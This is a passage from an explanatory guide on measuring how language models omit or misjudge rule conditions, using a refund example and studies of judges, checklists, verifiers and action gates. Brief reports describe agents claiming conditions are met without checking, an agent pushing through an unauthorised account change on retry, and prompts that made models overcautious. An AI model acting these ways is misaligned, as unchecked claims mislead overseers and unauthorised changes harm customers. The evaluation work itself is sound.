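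Another of their experiments gives stronger evidence of what the models use. The researchers blocked later parts of the computation from using the words where the user had stated a value. The share of correct values fell from 47–61%, depending on the model, to 20–24%. Blocking other text of the same length made almost no difference. This resembles changing the voucher fact in a refund case, except that the text stays the same and the model loses access to part of it.

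The models also sometimes acted on a value that the user had since changed. Hiding the old value corrected 17 of 28 such errors in Qwen-7B and 47 of 121 in Llama-8B, while hiding random or unrelated text corrected only 7% to 11%. In a refund case, a passenger might give the wrong claim date and then correct it. A model that uses the first date still checks the deadline, but with the wrong date.

An evaluator without access to a model's activations can use the field-name test if the software lets them write the start of the model's answer. After a wrong approval, the evaluator adds the line "Voucher accepted:" to the model's answer and lets the model continue. Suppose it writes "yes, 50 euros". If it then changes its decision, it could use the condition once the added line prompted it to. If it still approves the refund, the problem is in how it applies the condition.

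## Grading answers and calculating omission rates

Suppose a model decides 60 refund case sets, each with one valid claim and five claims that each fail one condition. A program compares the 360 decisions with the answer key and finds that 334, or 92.8%, are correct. That figure doesn't show whether the 26 errors are omissions or whether most of them concern the same condition. To find out, the evaluator has to grade the answers one condition at a time.

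### What to record for each condition

For every condition in the key, the grader chooses one of four labels:

- **correct:** the answer judges the condition correctly;
- **misjudged:** the answer discusses the condition but gets it wrong;
- **admitted omission:** the answer states that the model did not check the condition;
- **not mentioned.**

An unmentioned condition counts as a silent omission only if the decision is wrong in the way that skipping the condition would cause.

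Misjudged conditions need their own label because omissions can be a small part of the problem. Roy (2026), in *Beyond Omission*, gave three models 157 requests for help in English, in Bengali and in a mixture of the two. One request asked what to do when files suddenly have strange extensions and won't open. Each request came with a list of points that a good answer must contain, and a model judge gave a reason for every point that fell short. Of 3,132 judgements on critical points, 339 were below full credit:

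| Reason | Number | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Present but insufficient | 173 | 51% |
| Incorrect | 80 | 24% |
| Partly met | 48 | 14% |
| Omitted | 38 | 11% |

The two smaller models did clearly worse in Bengali than in English but omitted hardly any more points, so a count of omissions alone would not have shown this drop in performance.

Some of the weaker answers gave a safeguard but left out its condition. A list with the condition as a separate item would have counted this as an omission.

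### Programs, model judges and experts

Programs are the best graders for anything with a fixed form, such as a decision, an amount or a logged action. They can also catch omissions that leave no trace in the result. *CXBENCH* (Yu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of two agents that file the same dispute for a bank customer. The bank wants written confirmation, and US rules require it to tell the customer so and to provide an address. Only one agent does this, but a check of the result passes both because the filed disputes are identical.

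The benchmark has 120 tasks in six regulated fields and grades the outcome and the process separately. A program checks the log for things like the order of steps, and a model judge uses a checklist to assess what the agent told the customer. Across 840 runs by seven models, 69.3% reached the right outcome, but only 13.8% also passed every process check. In one insurance task, the agent submitted the correct review but never checked whether the person reporting the loss was authorized to do so. Not all process failures are omissions, since an agent that takes the right steps in the wrong order also fails.

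Of the 466 runs that reached the right outcome by a faulty process, the program checks alone would have caught 137 and the judge alone 428. An expert also labelled 120 runs and marked 93 of them as failures. The judge caught 83 of these, and the 10 it missed were among the 33 runs it passed. Yu and colleagues had used the expert's labels to refine the judge, so it may do worse on new runs.

A grader can also apply a condition that doesn't belong to the task. Yu and colleagues allowed GPT-5.4 to submit requests itself but kept the checks that forbade this. The share of runs that passed every check fell from 20.8% to 0.8%. With those checks removed, the share was 18.3%.

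Experts are still needed when grading requires interpretation, such as deciding whether "the 50 euros were a goodwill gesture" shows that the model considered condition 5. A model judge may interpret such answers differently. In the European Court study, model judges found lawfulness missing almost twice as often as law students did. But experts don't have to grade every answer. They can check a sample of a model judge's labels, and in the clinical-note study by Fox and colleagues, a physician reviewed 70 items in 58 minutes, which is enough for such a check.

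A random sample may contain almost no omissions. In Roy's data, models omitted about 1% of critical points, so a judge that never reported an omission would be right on about 99% of a random sample. Roy therefore drew 81 points from across the judge's different labels. For 79 of them, the reviewer agreed with the judge on whether the model had omitted the point.

The sample should also include items on which the judge and the expert first agreed. In an earlier test of the same judge, a reviewer re-examined eight disputed items, mixed with undisputed ones as decoys, and changed six to match the judge. This raised agreement on the safety checks from 95 of 99 to all 99. Roy acknowledges that the procedure could not reveal a mistake that the judge and the reviewer both made.

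### Asking about one condition at a time

Asking a model judge whether anything is missing from an answer is a poor way to find omissions. *AbsenceBench* (Fu, Shrivastava and colleagues, 2025) gave 14 models an original text and a copy with about a tenth of its lines removed, and asked which lines were missing. The texts were poems, number sequences and changes to computer code. The best average F1 was 71.2%, from Gemini 2.5 Flash with reasoning, and no model scored above 40% on code. When the researchers instead inserted lines that didn't belong into poems and code, all three models tested scored at least 86%. A simple program could find the missing lines by comparing the two texts.

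The paper attributes this to the model's attention mechanism, which relates each piece of text to the others and has nothing to relate to where a line is missing. Marking each gap raised Llama 4 Maverick's average from 40.2% to 62.1%. That fits the explanation, but a marker also shows where to look, which would help almost any reader. The models also did worse when fewer lines were missing. Part of this may come from F1 itself, because the same number of false alarms lowers precision more when there are fewer missing lines to find.

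These scores are from early 2025, and current models would probably do better. But the 2026 results for clinical notes and Chen and colleagues' results for answer keys show that judges still do poorly when they have to identify what is missing without help.

Fox and colleagues partly remedied this by having a model list the facts established in the consultation, then having the judge check whether the note contained each one. The table shows how often different judges scored a note with an omission below its correct version, where 0.5 is chance.

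| What the judge did | Little or no reasoning | High reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| Scored the whole note | 0.570 | 0.670 |
| Scored the whole note with a list of facts | 0.634 | 0.699 |
| Gave a verdict on each fact | 0.786 | – |

The list alone accounts for about a third of the improvement from 0.570 to 0.786, and the separate verdicts account for the rest. Reasoning helped, but less than the separate verdicts did.

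Averaging the verdicts loses much of this gain. In a version of the method that also graded how serious each fact was, correct notes contained an average of 95.3% of the listed facts, and notes with an omission contained 92.9%. Flagging notes whose percentage fell below a cut-off detected 7.6% of the omissions and wrongly flagged 2.1% of the correct notes. Using the same verdicts to flag any note that lacked a critical fact detected 20.6% of the omissions, with the same false-alarm rate. An evaluator should likewise keep the five verdicts on a refund answer separate.

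Fox's judges first needed a list of about 40 facts from a conversation. For refunds, the answer key already provides the list. Roy's judge also had a ready-made list, averaging fewer than five points per request, which may be why it identified omissions so well. For the refund rule, a suitable question is "Which sentence says whether the passenger accepted a voucher? Quote it, or write 'none'." A program can then check that the quoted sentence appears in the answer.

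### Testing a grader with planted omissions

Before relying on a grader, the evaluator can test it on answers with known faults:

1. Collect answers that an expert has confirmed deal correctly with all five conditions.
2. Make two altered copies of each. In one, delete everything about one condition. In the other, reverse the judgement on that condition.
3. Show the grader the original and the copies separately and in random order.
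4. Calculate how often it detects each kind of fault, and how often it reports a fault in the originals.

The first step matters because existing reference answers may be faulty. Fox and colleagues compared 98 clinical reference notes from public collections with the transcripts and found at least one material discrepancy in every note.

Deleting a condition completely is also difficult. In the corrected clinical notes, 32% of the facts appeared in more than one place, and only 71 of 126 attempts to remove every trace of a fact passed verification. Leftover mentions make an omission very hard to detect. When a full restatement of the fact survived elsewhere in the note, the best method caught only 4 of 57 omissions. In a refund answer, a closing line such as "you also meet our voucher rule" would be a leftover mention.

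That method gave the judge a large reasoning budget and a single prompt to list the facts and check each one. On the full set of notes, the judge flagged 36.9% of those with omissions and 6.2% of the correct ones. If one note in ten had an omission, it would flag 9.3% of all notes. This is close to the true rate of 10%, but only 40% of the flagged notes would have an omission, and the judge would miss nearly two-thirds of the notes that did.

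With both error rates known, the evaluator can correct the total:

True rate = (flagged rate − false-alarm rate) / (detection rate − false-alarm rate)

Here, (0.093 − 0.062) / (0.369 − 0.062) gives 0.10. The correction works only if the planted omissions are about as hard to detect as real ones and the grader treats real answers like test answers. Fox and colleagues had flagged every note that scored below 10 out of 10, but this cut-off no longer worked on notes from commercial products. Only 55.8% of the commercial notes without a confirmed fault scored 10, compared with at least 90% of the correct notes in the benchmark.

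### From summaries to rules

In 2004, Nenkova and Passonneau introduced the Pyramid method, which grades a summary against a list of content it should include. Annotators split several human summaries of the same text into small units of content and weight each unit by the number of summaries that contain it. They then score a new summary by the units it includes. These weights suit summaries, where importance is a matter of opinion, but not an "all of" rule, because a condition that people rarely mention can still decide the case. Roy, who cites the method, takes the required points from the request itself and does not weight them by frequency.

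*RULEARENA* (Zhou, Hua and colleagues, 2024) is an early example of applying recall to rules. The benchmark has 816 problems and 95 real rules about airline baggage fees, basketball trades and income tax. For each problem, recall is the share of the required rules that the model used. A separate score measures the share of used rules that the model applied correctly.

Without a worked example in the prompt, Claude 3.5 Sonnet used 70% of the required rules on the easiest baggage problems and applied 93% of those correctly, but only 4% of its final answers were right. Zhou and colleagues also calculated recall for each rule across all the problems that needed it. Most of the rules with the lowest recall applied only in some situations, such as the surcharge for oversized bags. If the same is true of current models, exceptions and rarely used conditions deserve the most test cases.

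GPT-4o read the answers to determine which rules each model had used. On baggage and tax problems, every model scored 100% for using only relevant rules. The paper attributes this to clear rules, but the grading method may explain it. GPT-4o recorded each answer by filling in a template of the correct calculation, and the template may have had no place for an irrelevant rule.

Later benchmarks also score individual rules but use different evidence. CXBENCH adds logs, and Roy gives a reason for each failure. *InsClaimBench* includes only one rule in each request, so it can't show which rules a model would skip in a full policy.

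### The refund result in detail

The model in the opening example wrongly refused 2 of the 60 valid claims and wrongly approved 24 of the 300 invalid ones.

| Failed condition | Wrong approvals, out of 60 | Condition never mentioned | Miss rate | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Claim within 30 days | 1 | 0 | 1.7% | 0.3–9% |
| 2. Ticket bought from the airline | 2 | 1 | 3.3% | 0.9–11% |
| 3. Delay over three hours | 3 | 2 | 5.0% | 1.7–14% |
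| 4. Airline responsible | 3 | 2 | 5.0% | 1.7–14% |
| 5. No voucher accepted | 15 | 13 | 25.0% | 16–37% |

The miss rate is the share of cases failing a condition that the model approved anyway. It includes both omissions and misjudged conditions. The intervals use Wilson's formula, as Yu and colleagues do for their pass rates:

Interval = [p + z²/2n ± z × √(p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n²)] / (1 + z²/n)

Here p is the observed rate, n is the number of cases and z is 1.96. The intervals for the first four conditions overlap almost completely, so the test can't rank them, but the voucher condition is clearly worse.

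In 18 of the 24 wrong approvals (75%), the answer never mentions the failed condition. These are apparent rather than confirmed omissions, because the model may have considered the condition without writing about it. The other six answers discuss the condition but misjudge it.

| Measure | Formula | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Omission rate for a condition | Omissions of the condition / cases in which it fails | Voucher: 13/60 = 21.7% |
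| Condition recall | Cases in which the model checked the condition / cases in which it fails | Voucher: 47/60 = 78.3% |
| Silent omission rate | Omissions that the answer does not admit / all single-failure cases | 18/300 = 6.0% |
| Omissions to misjudgements | Omissions / misjudged conditions | 18/6 = 3 |
| Case sets wholly correct | Sets with no errors / all sets | Between 34/60 and 45/60 |
| Severity-weighted omission rate | Sum of (weight × omissions) / sum of (weight × cases) | 44/420 = 10.5% |

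Condition recall is 1 minus the omission rate if both use the same cases. A model that refuses every claim would have a perfect score on both, so the evaluator also has to publish the rate of wrong refusals. Here that rate is 2 out of 60, or 3.3%.

The ratio of 3 is uncertain because it comes from only 24 errors. The 95% interval for the share of omissions is 55% to 88%, so the true ratio could be anywhere from about 1 to 7.

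The evaluator has to count the wholly correct sets directly, because their number depends on how the errors are distributed across sets, which the totals for each condition don't show. If all 26 errors fall in different sets, 34 sets are wholly correct. If the errors overlap as much as possible, the 15 sets with voucher errors contain all the other errors too, and 45 sets are wholly correct. If the errors are independent, about 37 sets would be wholly correct.

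In the severity-weighted rate, the voucher condition has a weight of 3 and each other condition has a weight of 1, on the view that paying someone twice is worse than paying a late claim. This raises the rate from 6.0% to 10.5%. Because the result depends on the weights, the evaluator should set them before the test and also publish the unweighted rate.

People and models need written criteria to assign such weights consistently. When Fox and colleagues had two models grade the severity of missing facts without written criteria, agreement was 0.177 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. With written criteria, it was 0.662, although the second comparison used a different pair of models and more facts.

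With a 25% miss rate, the model would wrongly approve about 2% of all claims because of a missed voucher. If each condition is met in 80% of claims, as assumed earlier, the voucher is the only reason for refusal in 8.2% of them, and 0.082 × 0.25 is about 0.02. The uncertainty in the miss rate gives a range of 1.3% to 3%. If only one passenger in 50 accepts a voucher, the figure falls to about 0.2%.

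Adding the other four conditions raises the share of claims wrongly approved from 2% to 3.3%, counting only claims that fail one condition. Because the model approves only about 35% of claims, roughly one refund in eleven would go to someone who wasn't entitled to it.

### Repeated runs and related cases

A single run of each case can't show whether a model always misses the voucher in some stories or sometimes misses it in all of them. Both patterns can produce a 25% miss rate, but they look different over three runs:

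| Result over three runs | Always misses it in 15 of 60 stories | Misses it in a quarter of runs in every story |
|---|---|---|
| Average miss rate | 25% | 25% |
| Stories missed in at least two runs | 25% | 16% |
| Stories missed at least once | 25% | 58% |

Fox and colleagues took the majority verdict from repeated runs of each judge before testing for significance, so that extra runs did not count as extra notes. For the model under test, a majority verdict can hide occasional omissions. The average miss rate better reflects what customers will experience, because each customer gets one answer.

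Many published results come from single runs. Yu and colleagues kept one run per model and task, and Roy collected one answer per model, request and language. *IatroBench* (2026) scores the harm from omissions in medical answers on a scale of 0 to 4. It averages five answers per model for 18 of its scenarios but uses one for the other 42. On one of the 18, Gemini's average was 0.2. If the scores were whole numbers, four answers scored 0 and one scored 1, so a single run would probably have shown no harm.

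The intervals above also assume that the 60 case sets tell 60 different stories. Suppose instead that the evaluator wrote 12 stories and made five slightly different sets from each. The usual correction for such related cases is:

Effective number of cases = n / [1 + (m − 1) × r]

Here m is the number of cases per story and r is the correlation between results within a story. With m = 5 and r = 0.5, the 60 voucher cases carry as much information as 20 independent ones. The interval around 25% then widens from 16–37% to 11–47%.

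An evaluator who doesn't know r can use a bootstrap that resamples whole stories. A program draws as many stories as the test contains, at random and with repeats allowed, and recalculates the miss rate. Each draw includes all of a story's versions and runs, just as Roy's analysis keeps each request together with its answers from every model and language. The program repeats this process 10,000 times and takes the middle 95% of the results as the interval. With only a dozen stories, this method tends to give intervals that are too narrow.

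## Using checklists and testing whether they work

A checklist is a list of conditions that each need an answer before the conclusion. Large-scale use of checklists in medicine has had mixed results, although they seem like an obvious remedy for omissions.

### Checklists in surgery

The World Health Organization's surgical checklist has 19 items, which the surgical team confirms aloud before the anaesthetic, before the first incision and before the patient leaves the operating room. In *A Surgical Safety Checklist to Reduce Morbidity and Mortality*, Haynes, Weiser and colleagues (2009) followed one group of patients before introducing the checklist and another group afterwards, in the same operating rooms at eight hospitals in eight countries. Urbach, Govindarajan and colleagues (2014), in *Introduction of Surgical Safety Checklists in Ontario, Canada*, made a similar comparison across 101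 hospitals in the province, where the government had begun to publish how often each hospital used a checklist.

| | Eight hospitals, before | After | Ontario, before | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Patients or operations | 3,733 | 3,955 | 109,341 | 106,370 |
| Deaths | 1.5% | 0.8% | 0.71% | 0.65% |
| Complications | 11.0% | 7.0% | 3.86% | 3.82% |

Both falls in the eight hospitals were statistically significant, but neither fall in Ontario was. The 95% confidence interval for Ontario runs from a 20% fall in the odds of death to a 3% rise, which is consistent with a modest benefit but not with the near-halving that Haynes and colleagues found.

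One possible reason is that Ontario had less to gain. Its death rate was already below the rate the eight hospitals reached with the checklist. This was probably in part because about 61% of Ontario's operations were on patients who went home the same day, compared with about 10% in the earlier study.

Staff may also have used the list superficially. Ontario hospitals reported using it in at least 98% of operations from mid-2010. Nearly all had some educational programme, but the province did not require formal team training. Hospitals can report using a checklist even when staff skip many of its items. *Implementing a surgical checklist* (Levy, Senter and Hawkins, 2012) found that staff at a children's hospital often did not follow individual items.

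The reasons for improvement differed among the eight hospitals. At one, the share of patients who received antibiotics correctly rose from 30% to 96%, and surgical-site infections fell from 20.5% to 3.6%. Three hospitals had to change where staff gave the antibiotics, so the checklist changed how staff worked as well as what they remembered. At another hospital, staff completed all six measured safety steps for 94% of patients both before and after adopting the checklist, yet complications fell from 11.6% to 7.0%. Those six steps can't explain that fall, but the new team briefings or the staff's knowledge that they were part of a study might.

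Urbach and colleagues also cite a Dutch hospital where staff fully completed a compulsory checklist in only 39% of operations. Compared with the period before the checklist, the odds of death were 77% lower for patients with a completed list and 57% higher for patients without one. Much of this difference probably arose because teams have less time to complete the list when a patient is close to death. An evaluator who compared a model's answers with and without a completed checklist could similarly overestimate the checklist's effect, because the model may complete it mainly in easy cases.

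*Postoperative Adverse Events Inconsistently Improved*, a review of 25 studies, describes two randomised trials. In India, a trial with 700 patients found fewer deaths with the checklist but no change in the total complication rate. In Norway, a trial with 4,475 patients found fewer complications, but its analysis excluded the 25.6% of operations in the checklist phase where staff had not complied. This exclusion reintroduces the selection bias that randomisation is meant to prevent.

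### Checklists for diagnosis

Most items on surgical checklists name an action. Diagnosis is closer to applying a rule, because the physician must judge and combine facts. In 2011, Ely, Graber and Croskerry proposed three kinds of diagnostic checklist: general advice on how to think, a list of diagnoses to consider for a given symptom, and a list of common pitfalls for a given disease.

Experiments with diagnostic checklists have given mixed results. Sibbald and colleagues reported in 2013 that experts made fewer errors in reading heart tracings when they used a checklist to verify their first reading. In a later experiment, Sibbald's team gave doctors in training a checklist about cognitive biases, one of medical content, or none. Neither checklist improved their diagnoses significantly. Later reviews suggest a small average benefit at best. Berbaum and colleagues tested a checklist for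 chest images, based on Tuddenham's idea of a fixed order, to reduce satisfaction of search, the tendency to miss further abnormalities after finding one. It did not solve the problem.

The checklists with the best results name a specific thing to check and require an answer while it can still change the outcome. Less evidence supports advice to think carefully. The studies differ in too many other ways to prove that these features caused the better results, but checklists with these features are a sensible starting point for models.

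### Five versions for a model

An evaluator can give a model a checklist in several ways, from a single sentence to a program that controls the answer.

| Version | What the evaluator adds | What can still go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Reminder | "Check every condition before you decide" | The model still has to find the conditions |
| Listed conditions | The rule's own conditions, one per line | The model skips an entry |
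| Verdict table | A quoted fact and a verdict for each condition, before the conclusion | The model fills in a verdict without checking, or ignores it |
| Separate calls | One request per condition | The model misjudges a condition |
| Controlling program | A program that keeps the list and returns incomplete answers | The list lacks a condition |

The refund rule already has numbered conditions, so listing them again adds little. A list is more useful for a provision like section 42305, whose conditions are spread over several subsections.

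For the verdict table, the prompt could tell the model to copy the words from the file that settle each condition, then write "met", "not met" or "undecidable". If no words settle it, the model writes "none" and marks the condition undecidable. It decides the claim only after the last row. For the woman with the 50-euro voucher, a correct table looks like this:

| Condition | Words from the file | Verdict |
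|---|---|---|
| Claim within 30 days | "Twelve days later she asks for her money back" | Met |
| Ticket bought from the airline | "books on the airline's website" | Met |
| Delay over three hours | "leaves four hours and twenty minutes late" | Met |
| Airline responsible | "the airline has no crew for it" | Met |
| No voucher accepted | "at the gate she accepts a voucher for 50 euros" | Not met |

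The conclusion is a refusal, because she accepted a voucher.

The table comes before the decision because each part of a model's answer can depend only on what comes before it. A table written after the decision can justify the decision but can't change it. The quotation comes before the verdict for the same reason.

A program can check that all five rows are complete and that the quoted words appear in the file. It can also work out the result from the verdicts: a refund if all five are met, a refusal if any is not met, and otherwise a question to the passenger. These checks catch a model that writes "not met" beside the voucher and then approves the refund, but not one that copies an irrelevant sentence and writes "met" beside it.

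Checking each condition in a separate call makes it impossible to skip a listed condition, but it can cost several times as much because each request repeats the passenger's story. It also works badly for conditions that depend on each other. For example, whether the airline was responsible for the delay may depend on which of two delays the passenger means.

### Lists that the model has to manage itself

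Earlier results give little reason to expect instructions alone to help much. In the Court study, listing the legal steps improved coverage but not accuracy. The safety prompt in the premature-closure experiments reduced early answers, but many remained. In the experiments by Li and colleagues, prompting models to start by listing preconditions made them more overcautious.

Kang, Yu and Hwang (2026), in *POLICYGUIDE*, compared a list managed by the model itself with one managed by a separate verifier. They turned the policies in τ²-bench, a customer-service benchmark, into flow charts of the required steps. In one version, the agent, GPT-5.4, had the flow chart in its own prompt. In another, a second copy of GPT-5.4 used the chart to follow the conversation and told the agent which step came next before each reply to the customer. Ordinary code stored the current position in the chart. The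 table shows the share of tasks that the agent solved in all four runs.

| | Airline, 50 tasks | Retail, 40 tasks | Telecom, 40 tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Policy only | 46.0% | 57.5% | 25.0% |
| Flow chart in the agent's prompt | 48.0% | 35.0% | 32.5% |
| Verifier with the policy text | 52.0% | 57.5% | 35.0% |
| Verifier with the flow chart | 62.0% | 72.5% | 67.5% |

With the chart in its own prompt, the agent solved one more airline task and three more telecom tasks, but nine fewer retail tasks. Adding a correct description of the procedure can therefore make an agent worse, though a list of five conditions might not do the same harm, because it is shorter and simpler than a flow chart.

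The verifier's gain in retail is less certain than it appears in the table. On the full set of 114 retail tasks, the verifier raised the share from 59.6% to 61.4%, a difference of two tasks that is not statistically significant. The gain in telecom is much more certain, with the share rising from 19.3% to 61.4% on the full set. Telecom policies contain long sequences of diagnosis, instruction and verification, in which an agent can easily lose track of its current step.

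Kang and colleagues also checked directly for skipped steps. Two of them independently worked out which steps each of the 40 telecom tasks required, and in what order, then agreed on a final version. The agent got the right result and followed every step in 17.5% of 160 runs without help, and in 56.2% with the verifier and flow chart. Among the runs with the right result, the agent had followed every step in 35.4% without help and 63.4% with it. A score based only on results would have counted all of these runs as successes, including those with skipped or misordered steps.

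The verifier costs about $0.40 per conversation. It blocks an unauthorised change to the customer's account the first time, but if the agent immediately tries again, the change goes through.

### Tracking what the model has verified

A search agent, a model that answers questions by repeatedly searching the web, has to track conditions as new evidence arrives. In *When Is Enough Not Enough?*, Ko, Kim and colleagues (2026) collected 215 questions whose answers had to meet at least three independent conditions. They counted an answer as underverified if the agent had not found evidence for every condition, even if the answer was correct.

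The LiveLedger tool updates a table after each search. For every candidate answer, the table shows whether the evidence supports each condition, contradicts it or leaves it open. The agent sees the table before it decides what to do next.

| Agent | Underverified answers | Correct answers |
|---|---|---|
| gpt-oss-120b | 76.3% → 49.8% | 39.1% → 50.7% |
| gpt-oss-20b | 62.8% → 57.7% | 36.3% → 41.4% |
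| Tongyi DeepResearch | 52.1% → 51.4% | 56.7% → 58.9% |

The paper's summary gives the largest fall in underverified answers, 26.5 percentage points, but the other two agents improved by only 5.1 and 0.7 points. Making gpt-oss-120b continue searching without the table achieved most of the largest fall, reducing underverified answers to 52.9%. However, this took an average of 70.5 turns, against 41.6 with LiveLedger, and accuracy rose only to 41.3%. The table therefore helped mainly by letting the agent find better answers with less searching.

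The measurement may also favour LiveLedger. For the agent with the largest gain, gpt-oss-120b ran the agent, updated the table and later judged which answers were underverified. If it wrongly accepted some evidence while updating the table, it may well have accepted it again when judging the answers. This bias can't explain the whole improvement, because people found 93% of a sample of its judgements correct and GPT-5 separately graded the final answers.

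Ko and colleagues also recorded how the agents failed. In a premature exit, the agent finishes without verifying or even addressing some condition. In a bare assertion, it claims without evidence that a condition is met. LiveLedger reduced premature exits by 10.7 points for gpt-oss-20b but increased bare assertions by 5.6 points. For Tongyi DeepResearch, premature exits fell by 2.3 points and bare assertions rose by 7.9 points. In both cases, gpt-oss-20b kept the table. Instead of skipping some conditions, these agents may have claimed they were met without checking.

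### Checks before an action

*Think Before You Act* (2026) describes JevAct, a gate that checks an agent's action, such as cancelling a booking, just before it happens. A language model first turns the policy into yes-or-no questions and code. The code checks facts in the records, such as dates and amounts, and a smaller model answers questions about the conversation, such as whether the customer confirmed the change. If the action fails a check, the gate returns it to the agent with the reason.

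A plain list of questions can't represent alternatives, so JevAct also has a formula that combines the answers. For the airline's cancellation policy, the formula has to allow a cancellation when any one of the four grounds applies. Without the formula, the gate would block a business-class passenger for lacking insurance.

The experiment includes a placebo, a gate that returns every change to the agent once without checking anything. GPT-4.1 attempted each of 50 airline tasks once per setting.

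| Setting | Tasks solved |
|---|---|
| No gate | 50.0% |
| Placebo | 50.0% |
| Questions only | 57.1% |
| Program code only | 68.0% |
| Questions and code | 72.0% |

The placebo did not help GPT-4.1, so the model needed to be told what was wrong. The program code produced most of the gain, and adding the questions solved only two more tasks. For gpt-oss-120b, the full gate raised the share of tasks solved in all three runs from 32% to 42%. Sending back every change, or changes chosen at random, raised it just as much, so a second chance helped this model as much as the checklist did.

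The results also depend on the simulated customer. In the main telecom test, all eight agents became more reliable, including Claude Opus 5.5, whose share of tasks solved in all three runs rose from 74.6% to 82.5%. When gpt-oss-120b played the customer instead of GPT-4.1, the telecom gain disappeared.

Bouchekir, Safin and Bueno Momcilovic (2026), in *From Natural Language Policies to Executable Obligations*, go further and have a program calculate what the agent still has to do. Their system controls functions in a car. One rule requires the agent to close any window that is more than 20% open when it turns on the air conditioning. Suppose the driver's window is 25% open, the passenger's is fully open, one rear window is closed and the other is 10% open. If the agent proposes only to turn on the air conditioning, the program returns the proposal with the exact commands for closing the two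 front windows. It also simulates the proposed actions, so it detects when the agent is about to open a window that the rule requires it to close.

Claude Opus 4.8 with this system solved 24 of 30 hidden test tasks at least once in three tries, compared with 20 for the organisers' baseline. It solved 16 in all three tries, compared with 15. With so few tasks, this one-task gain in reliability could easily be due to chance. The system used 362,000 tokens per try instead of 82,000, and each turn took 19.2 seconds instead of 3.2.

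Legal AI systems can check a rule's elements in a similar way. *LegalGraphRAG* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) attaches a "diagnostic checklist" to each article of Chinese criminal law, with questions such as whether the defendant was an adult. A model called the auditor compares the facts of the case with the checklist and removes articles that don't apply. Without the auditor, accuracy in predicting the charge fell from 40.9% to 37.5%. The auditor also uses official interpretations of the law, so the experiment doesn't show how much of the difference comes from the checklist.

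### Conditions missing from the list

A checklist can make some omissions more likely. If the list covers only the first four refund conditions, a model may treat it as complete and overlook vouchers more often than it would with the rule alone. Students with an automated aid made the same kind of error in Skitka's flight experiment.

With a controlling program, the error becomes certain. A program that works out the result from four conditions will approve every claim that fails only the fifth. Suppose a model misses 25% of failed conditions without a list and 5% of those on a list, while a controlling program misses all of those that its list lacks. The list reduces omissions overall only if the share of missing conditions, u, satisfies:

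u < (a − b) / (c − b)

If a model misses 25% of conditions without a checklist, but with one misses 5% of the listed conditions and all of the unlisted ones, the checklist reduces the overall miss rate only if it leaves out less than (0.25 − 0.05) / (1 − 0.05), or 21%, of the conditions. A refund checklist that leaves out one of five conditions would reduce the rate only from 25% to 24%, and most of the remaining errors would concern the omitted condition. This calculation assumes that all the conditions are otherwise equally likely to be missed.

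The experiments above show that incomplete lists are common, but none measures how much they increase omissions. In a sample of 260 actions that JevAct's developers labelled, 101 were wrong, and 42 of those violated nothing on the list. The questions covered the policy, but these actions went wrong in other ways, such as not matching what the customer had asked for. The developers had also removed 17 of the 86 airline questions because the smaller model kept reporting violations. Bouchekir and colleagues report that their checks also return nothing when no compiled rule covers the task.

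Badly worded entries can have the same effect. When JevAct's developers had a model turn a telecom policy into a checklist, one step became "enable roaming, or the user is not travelling". The gate could then treat the step as settled even though nobody had asked whether the user was travelling. They fixed this by telling the model that a condition nobody has discussed does not count as ruled out.

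The full rule should therefore stay in the prompt alongside the list. The verdict table can end with a row for any other sentence in the policy that affects the claim. This row is only a partial safeguard, because models are poor at detecting what is missing from a list, including lists they wrote themselves. Whoever maintains the checklist also has to update it whenever the policy changes.

### Comparing the versions in a trial

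A checklist makes the prompt longer, makes the model write more and often has it review the case a second time. Any of these could improve its answers. The evaluator can separate these effects from the effect of the list by comparing each version with its own placebo, a prompt without the list that matches it in length, amount of writing and number of reviews.

| Version | Placebo |
|---|---|
| Reminder | A sentence of the same length that asks for polite language |
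| Listed conditions | Five neutral sentences about the airline's website |
| Verdict table | A table of five quotations from the file, with the number of words in each |
| Separate calls | Five separate decisions on the whole claim, of which the majority counts |
| Controlling program | A program that returns the same share of answers, chosen at random |

The trial also needs one version where the model gets only the rule, and another where it gets a verdict table with one condition missing. The missing condition should differ between stories, so that the result doesn't depend on how easy a single condition, such as the one about vouchers, is to notice. The answer key must come from people who did not write the checklist, because the trial can't detect a condition that is missing from both.

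Every version and placebo gets the same cases, each in a separate conversation. Each story has 16 cases: the six in the refund set, the five extra approvals and the five cases with a necessary fact removed. With 80 stories, that makes 1,280 cases for each of the 12 settings, or 15,360 in total before any repeated runs.

Eighty stories should be enough to detect a large effect. If the verdict table corrects a missed voucher in 18% of stories and causes a new miss in 3%, about 71 stories give an 80% chance of detecting the difference from the placebo. The evaluator should choose this main comparison in advance, because with many comparisons some will look significant by chance.

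The fair measure of omissions is the miss rate on the single-failure cases. Counting the conditions that an answer doesn't mention would make the verdict table look perfect even if it changed no decisions, because a completed table mentions every condition. For "separate calls" and the controlling program, the evaluator scores the decision that reaches the passenger.

**Wrong refusals.** A checklist may make the model stricter about every claim, including the six valid ones in each story.

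When the file doesn't say whether the passenger accepted the voucher, the correct verdict is "undecidable". The share of these cases in which the model writes "met" shows how often it ticks the box without evidence. The evaluator can also compare cases in which the passenger accepts the voucher with cases in which the passenger declines it. If the model writes "met" in both, its verdict in that row doesn't depend on the facts.

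**Resource use** includes tokens, time and fees for every request, even for answers that a program returns. The results should include incomplete tables and cases in which the program gives up after several attempts. Otherwise the trial would repeat the problem with the excluded operations in Norway.

Suppose the model misses the voucher in 25% of cases with the rule alone, 19% with the placebo table and 9% with the verdict table. The extra quoting and writing account for 6 points of the 16-point improvement, so asking about the conditions accounts for only 10. Suppose also that wrong refusals rise from 3% to 5% of valid claims.

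If each condition is met in 80% of claims, as in earlier examples, about 82 of every 1,000 claims fail only because of the voucher, and 328 are valid. The verdict table would prevent about 13 wrong refunds and cause about 7 wrong refusals. The airline would pay about $31 for each wrong refund prevented at PolicyGuide's fee of $0.40 per conversation, or about 13 cents at the $0.0017 per task that JevAct's developers estimate for their checking model. A verdict table adds only a few lines to a single answer, so its cost may matter less to the airline than the seven passengers who lose a valid refund.
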